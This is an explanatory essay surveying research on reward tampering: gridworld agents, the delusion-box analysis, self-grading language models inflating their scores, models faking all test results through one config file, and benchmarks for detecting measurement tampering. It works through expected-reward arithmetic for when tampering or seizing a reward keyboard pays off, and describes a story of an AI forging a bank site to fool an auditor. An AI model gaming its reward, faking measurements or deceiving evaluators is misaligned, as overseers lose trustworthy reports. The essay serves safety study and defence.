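It isn't clear that the trained agents had learned to tamper. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on about 14% of steps. In the door task, the trained agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% or 27% when needs grew faster. The two figures in each pair come from versions of the training method that differed in one detail. The agents' other choices remained close to random. Metoyer prefers to say that they failed to learn the task.

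He offers an explanation that he hasn't tested. Even an almost random agent presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects most of the available relief. The frequent small rewards for relief may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The results of adding a penalty for each press are consistent with this explanation. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.01, but all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1.

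So these agents altered the input to their own reward function without planning to, without a self-model, and without gaining by it overall. The needs were inside the agent only in the sense that the program stored them there. The learning algorithm received them as three numbers in the observation, alongside the picture of the room.

### When the reward mechanism is hard to reach

In all these worlds, the agent could easily reach the means of tampering. A critic could object that real reward mechanisms are rare and guarded, so an agent would never find a way to alter them by accident. It would have to plan, and for that it might need to know which mechanism was its own.

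Arithmetic supports the first half of this objection. An agent that picks among four moves at random makes a particular sequence of ten moves about once in a million attempts, and a sequence of twenty about once in a trillion. In practice, Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because when they were too far apart, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that tampering was possible.

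The blocks also let the agents improve their tampering gradually, because pushing a block a short way changed the reward a little. A mechanism guarded by a password would give no reward until every character was right. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through specific sequences of moves. An agent could in principle use it to set its own score, but random play is very unlikely to produce such a sequence.

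The number of moves needed to tamper can be a misleading guide to how easily an agent will discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues point out that some agents choose among large actions, such as instructions that another system carries out, and one such action can set off a long sequence of small ones. A language model that can run commands may need only one line to rewrite a scoring file. Agents also discover tampering more easily when the evaluator is part of the task. An assistant that talks to its user all day will influence the user's judgement by accident, and training can strengthen whatever influence raises the ratings.

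If trial and error fails, the agent needs a model of where its reward comes from. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes how a planner might acquire one. The planner assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about the world. One is that its reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard in Oxford. A more benign one is that seizing the keyboard would earn little reward, because it wouldn't satisfy the operators. Both fit the evidence as long as the planner leaves the keyboard alone, so it has a reason to test them.

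Suppose that honest work yields a reward of 1 per day for 100 days, or 100 in total. Seizing the keyboard yields 10 per day if the first hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. If the planner gives that hypothesis a probability of 10%, trying the keyboard for a day and then continuing with whatever works is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 99, or about 189. With these invented numbers, the test has the higher expected reward even if the probability is only 0.2%. As a remedy, the paper proposes an agent that values each plan by its reward under the worst hypothesis the agent takes seriously. Such an agent would leave the keyboard alone because it would expect no reward from seizing it.

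The keyboard hypothesis involves some self-location, because it specifies where in the world the planner's actions take effect and where its reward comes from. This makes it a simple case of the "bridging hypothesis" that Demski and Garrabrant discuss. But it needn't describe the planner's own program, training or decision-making.

Keeping control of the mechanism afterwards might take far more planning. According to the same paper, stable control could plausibly require power over all existing infrastructure, since people would try to repair the damage. But a planner that maximises its observed reward can foresee a repair as an event that lowers a number, just as it can foresee a power cut. It doesn't have to consider what it would want once the repair had changed its reward function. Only a planner that judges the future by its present reward function has to consider that, and such a planner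 has no reason to seize the keyboard to get a higher number.

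## What if the agent and its evaluator share sensors or are one system?

A robot that hides an object from a judge's camera may still be able to steer using the positions of its own joints. If it steers using the judge's camera instead, hiding the object can deprive it of information it needs. The overlap is even greater when a language model grades its own answers, because the same network writes and grades them.

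### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what idealised agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. The agents resemble AIXI, the ideal learner described earlier. Everything an agent observes passes through a "delusion box", a program the agent writes as part of each action. At first the program changes nothing. The agents don't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume the agents have explored enough to become confident that it does.

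| Agent | What it values | Does it keep using the box? | What it puts in its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the input | Yes | The highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | The sight of the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes | A sequence that is easy to predict |
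| Knowledge-seeking | Learning as much as possible about its environment | No | – |

Suppose the highest reward is 1, the reinforcement learning agent gives the box a probability P of existing, and it expects an average reward of r̄ from working without the box if the box does exist. Using the box then brings at least P on average. Not using it brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always pays the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

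P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent must be more than two-thirds sure of the box. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because the value of its goal halves with every step of delay. If it can fake the sight of the goal in one step but needs four to reach the actual goal, a probability above 1/8 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it can't learn anything about the world from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs.

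When the reinforcement learning agent uses the box, it only has to replace its reward, so it can still see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them. The box can do either kind of tampering defined earlier. Overwriting the reward is reward-function tampering, while showing a false goal to a fixed rule is input tampering.

None of this requires a model of an overseer, since the agents only have to predict which inputs will follow which actions. A self-model becomes relevant when Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that values only the survival of its original code, because it gets the full reward as long as that code is running the box. To plan for this, the agent has to predict what altered code would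 do in its place, and Ring and Orseau's formula includes that prediction. The agent also has to watch for threats, which it can do because it has changed only the reward. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for threats would expose it to inputs it can't predict.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues built a similar problem into a version of their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld in which the reward rule never changes. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to a square in its view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear.

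The intended solution is to step up, push the one real diamond to the right into the goal area, and stop. But an agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This is input tampering, because the reward rule counts these diamonds correctly.

The agent and the reward rule share the same view, so an agent that tampers with it can no longer see what is really in the four squares. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reduces the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need that information to choose its next actions. The loss hardly matters in a small grid with a fixed layout, where the agent can find the goal area by counting its steps.

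The loss could matter more in a dangerous world. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step for 100 steps and tampering earns 4 points per step, but an agent that can't see has a 5% chance at each step of falling into a hole, which ends the episode. Tampering then earns about 80 points on average, less than the 100 from honest work. If the evaluator had its own camera and the agent tampered only with that one, it would still see the holes and would earn 400. Separate sensors can therefore make tampering more attractive, although they may also make it harder.

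An agent that shares sensors with its evaluator may still tamper with them. If the chance of falling were 3%, tampering would earn about 127 points and would again be the better choice. The agent may also have no more need to see. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to have arrived. The car then stops driving, so it no longer needs to know where it is.

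An agent could learn by trial and error whether blindness is worth the extra reward. To work this out in advance, it would have to predict that it will choose worse actions when it can't see. That prediction requires a model of how its later choices depend on its observations, but not a model of the judge or of its own training.

### Paying the agent for what it believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a remedy that gives the agent a reason to keep its observations accurate. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and its reward depends on what the model implies about the world instead of on what the agent observes. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He can't see or hear them, so he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film shows him false images, but it doesn't change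 what he believes about the dogs.

He gives a small example with three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. A fixed rule calculates the new *s* from the previous *r* and *v*, with a 1% chance of flipping the result. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*. It makes an on-off choice at every step, and its reward is the probability its model assigns to that choice matching *r*. It can also overwrite what it sees.

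The agent always knows *r* if it leaves its view alone, because it saw the value of *s* one step earlier. If it overwrites its view, it has to predict *r*, and each step adds a 1% chance of a flip it can't see. Its confidence gradually falls towards 50%, and its reward falls from 1 towards 0.5. The false images don't help, because the agent's model accounts for the overwriting. Hibbard proves that the agent never uses its delusion box.

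He acknowledges that he has shown this by example and hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on chance, because in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

Another limit is that the designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a rule that assigns a value of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy. The agent then has to match John Smith and his health to something in its model, and it may find no match or several. The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol.

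Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. A model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), but represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. A reward function written for the original model would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its current model, just as some agents protect their current reward function. An agent might also game the reward function by finding beliefs that the function misinterprets.

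The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is done. They do in the fake-diamond gridworld, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that some belief-based reward function would solve the problem there.

In a related approach, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that treats the reward signal as evidence about what it should value. A constraint based on the agent's beliefs limits which actions it may take, without requiring the designers to list the actions that count as wireheading.

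Hibbard's agent needs a model of its own sensors to know which actions will blind it, but it doesn't need to represent its own motives. His 2013 note gives a different argument that does involve motives. He doesn't take methamphetamine because he predicts that addiction would stop him from caring about his health and his wife. An agent that protects its reward function reasons the same way, and it needs a model of itself to do so.

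### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested a more direct way for an agent to control its evaluation. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Software scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

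The experiment compared three ways of setting the reward. In the control condition, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used identical prompts, so any extra grade inflation in the selfgrade condition came from the model's control over its reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

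When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the other 0.55 occurred without it. Some of that 0.55 may come from how accuracy was measured, since a good summary can get a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference summary.

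Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive early in training. But a model that always gives itself a grade of 1 has an inflation of exactly 1 minus its accuracy, so it will seem to inflate less on tasks it does well. The difference between 0.92 and 0.20 could therefore mostly reflect how hard the tasks were.

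REINFORCE can produce this inflation in the same way it can produce the software assistant's habit of hiding errors. A grade of 1 is above the running average of rewards until that average reaches 1, so the updates make that grade more likely whether or not the answer was correct.

Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition, the grade was the only source of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't destroy that ability.

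Here the agent is its own evaluator, but it can inflate its grade without a model of itself or of an overseer. A program that printed random grades would learn to print 1 under the same updates. Unlike inflating a grade, grading accurately requires the model to represent how good its own answer is.

Unlike the agent that covered its view with fake diamonds, the model loses nothing by inflating its grade, because it doesn't use the grade for anything else. If it used the grade to decide whether to try again, a false grade could lead it to submit a bad answer. That risk would deter inflation only if the reward also depended on the quality of the final answer.

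This case is hard to classify. Africa and Ting treat the grade as an observation of the answer's quality, so a false grade would be input tampering. But the network that writes the answer also contains the standard for judging it, and training changes that standard, so this could equally be reward-function tampering. It could even count as gaming, because the software was written to reward high grades and did so correctly. As Everitt and colleagues argued, somebody has to decide which part of the system is the reward function before the case can be classified.

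Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they have no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys it. To do this, the model would have to understand how people use the grades and know that they affect its own future. The overconfidence in the honest condition isn't evidence of this, since a model can be bad at judging its summaries. A better test would be to vary who the model is told will read its grades, without training it further.

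### Making several measurements agree

An engineer can also make tampering harder by adding sensors. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which an AI system interferes with several measurements at once so that they all falsely indicate success. They wrote that this might occur with more capable models. They built four datasets in which the measurements sometimes disagree with the truth, but didn't train any system to tamper with measurements.

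| Dataset | What the measurements should establish | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after short pieces of code have run | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches a profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
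| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | The best technique beat the baselines but not by enough to match training on true labels |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Usually five to ten tests | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

In one vault example, a robber takes the diamond but leaves behind a rock that is just as hard. Code has already changed the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and description. The measurements of hardness, shine and description are therefore all positive, although the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the diamond is still there.

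The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without any labelled examples of tampering. A detector gets a "trusted" set of simple cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an "untrusted" set of harder cases, in which they may not. It scores well if it usually ranks a real positive above a fake one when given one of each.

The most successful technique on the stories relied on evidence that failed tampering can leave. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish cases with contradictory measurements from trusted cases. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar inside the model to tampering that had partly failed. In the text and program datasets, measurements can contradict each other without any tampering, so contradictions are much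 weaker evidence of it.

Roger and colleagues write in one passage that no technique for the vault came close to a detector trained on the true labels, but in the discussion they write that some almost matched it. They also caution that nothing in their datasets was trained to evade the detectors. This matters because, in an earlier experiment on movable reward blocks, the agent that trained against a tampering detector learned to avoid setting it off.

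Language models have since learned to fake several measurements during actual training. The models Golechha and colleagues trained could submit one configuration file that changed every test result to "passed". Faking ten tests took no more effort than faking one, because all the results went through the same program. Extra measurements offer little protection if an agent can interfere with something they share.

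Several independent measurements are harder to fake by accident than one. An agent with a 1% chance of accidentally faking each of three independent sensors will fake all three about once in a million attempts. But if each positive reading earns a separate reward, the agent can learn the three tricks one at a time, each as a simple habit. It then needs no richer model than an agent that has learned to fool one camera.

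The designers can block this gradual route by penalising disagreement. Suppose that the task hasn't been done, and that the agent earns 1 if all three sensors are positive, 0 if none is and −1 if they disagree. It fakes each sensor independently with probability p. Faking one particular sensor gains 2 points if the agent has faked both of the others, loses 1 point if it has faked neither, and makes no difference otherwise. The average gain is

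2p² − (1 − p)²

This is negative until p reaches about 0.41. Training would therefore discourage an agent from occasionally tampering with a sensor, even though tampering with all three would increase its reward. The agent could still learn to tamper with all three by finding a single action that fakes them all, by learning the tricks somewhere that didn't penalise disagreement, or, failing those, by planning.

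To fool several sensors instead of one camera, a planner would need to model what each sensor registers and which combinations of readings look normal. A fake video of an empty room, for example, would have to match the readings of a motion detector. This broader model of the sensors still doesn't include anyone's beliefs, because a fixed rule can check whether readings agree.

A person who can choose what to check next is harder to fool. In one of the generated stories, the AI plans to forge the bank's website, send the auditor a deceptive email and invent a network of transactions. That plan depends on where the auditor will look and what they will believe. But GPT-4 wrote the story from a prompt, so the story illustrates what such a plan would involve but doesn't show that any trained agent has made one.
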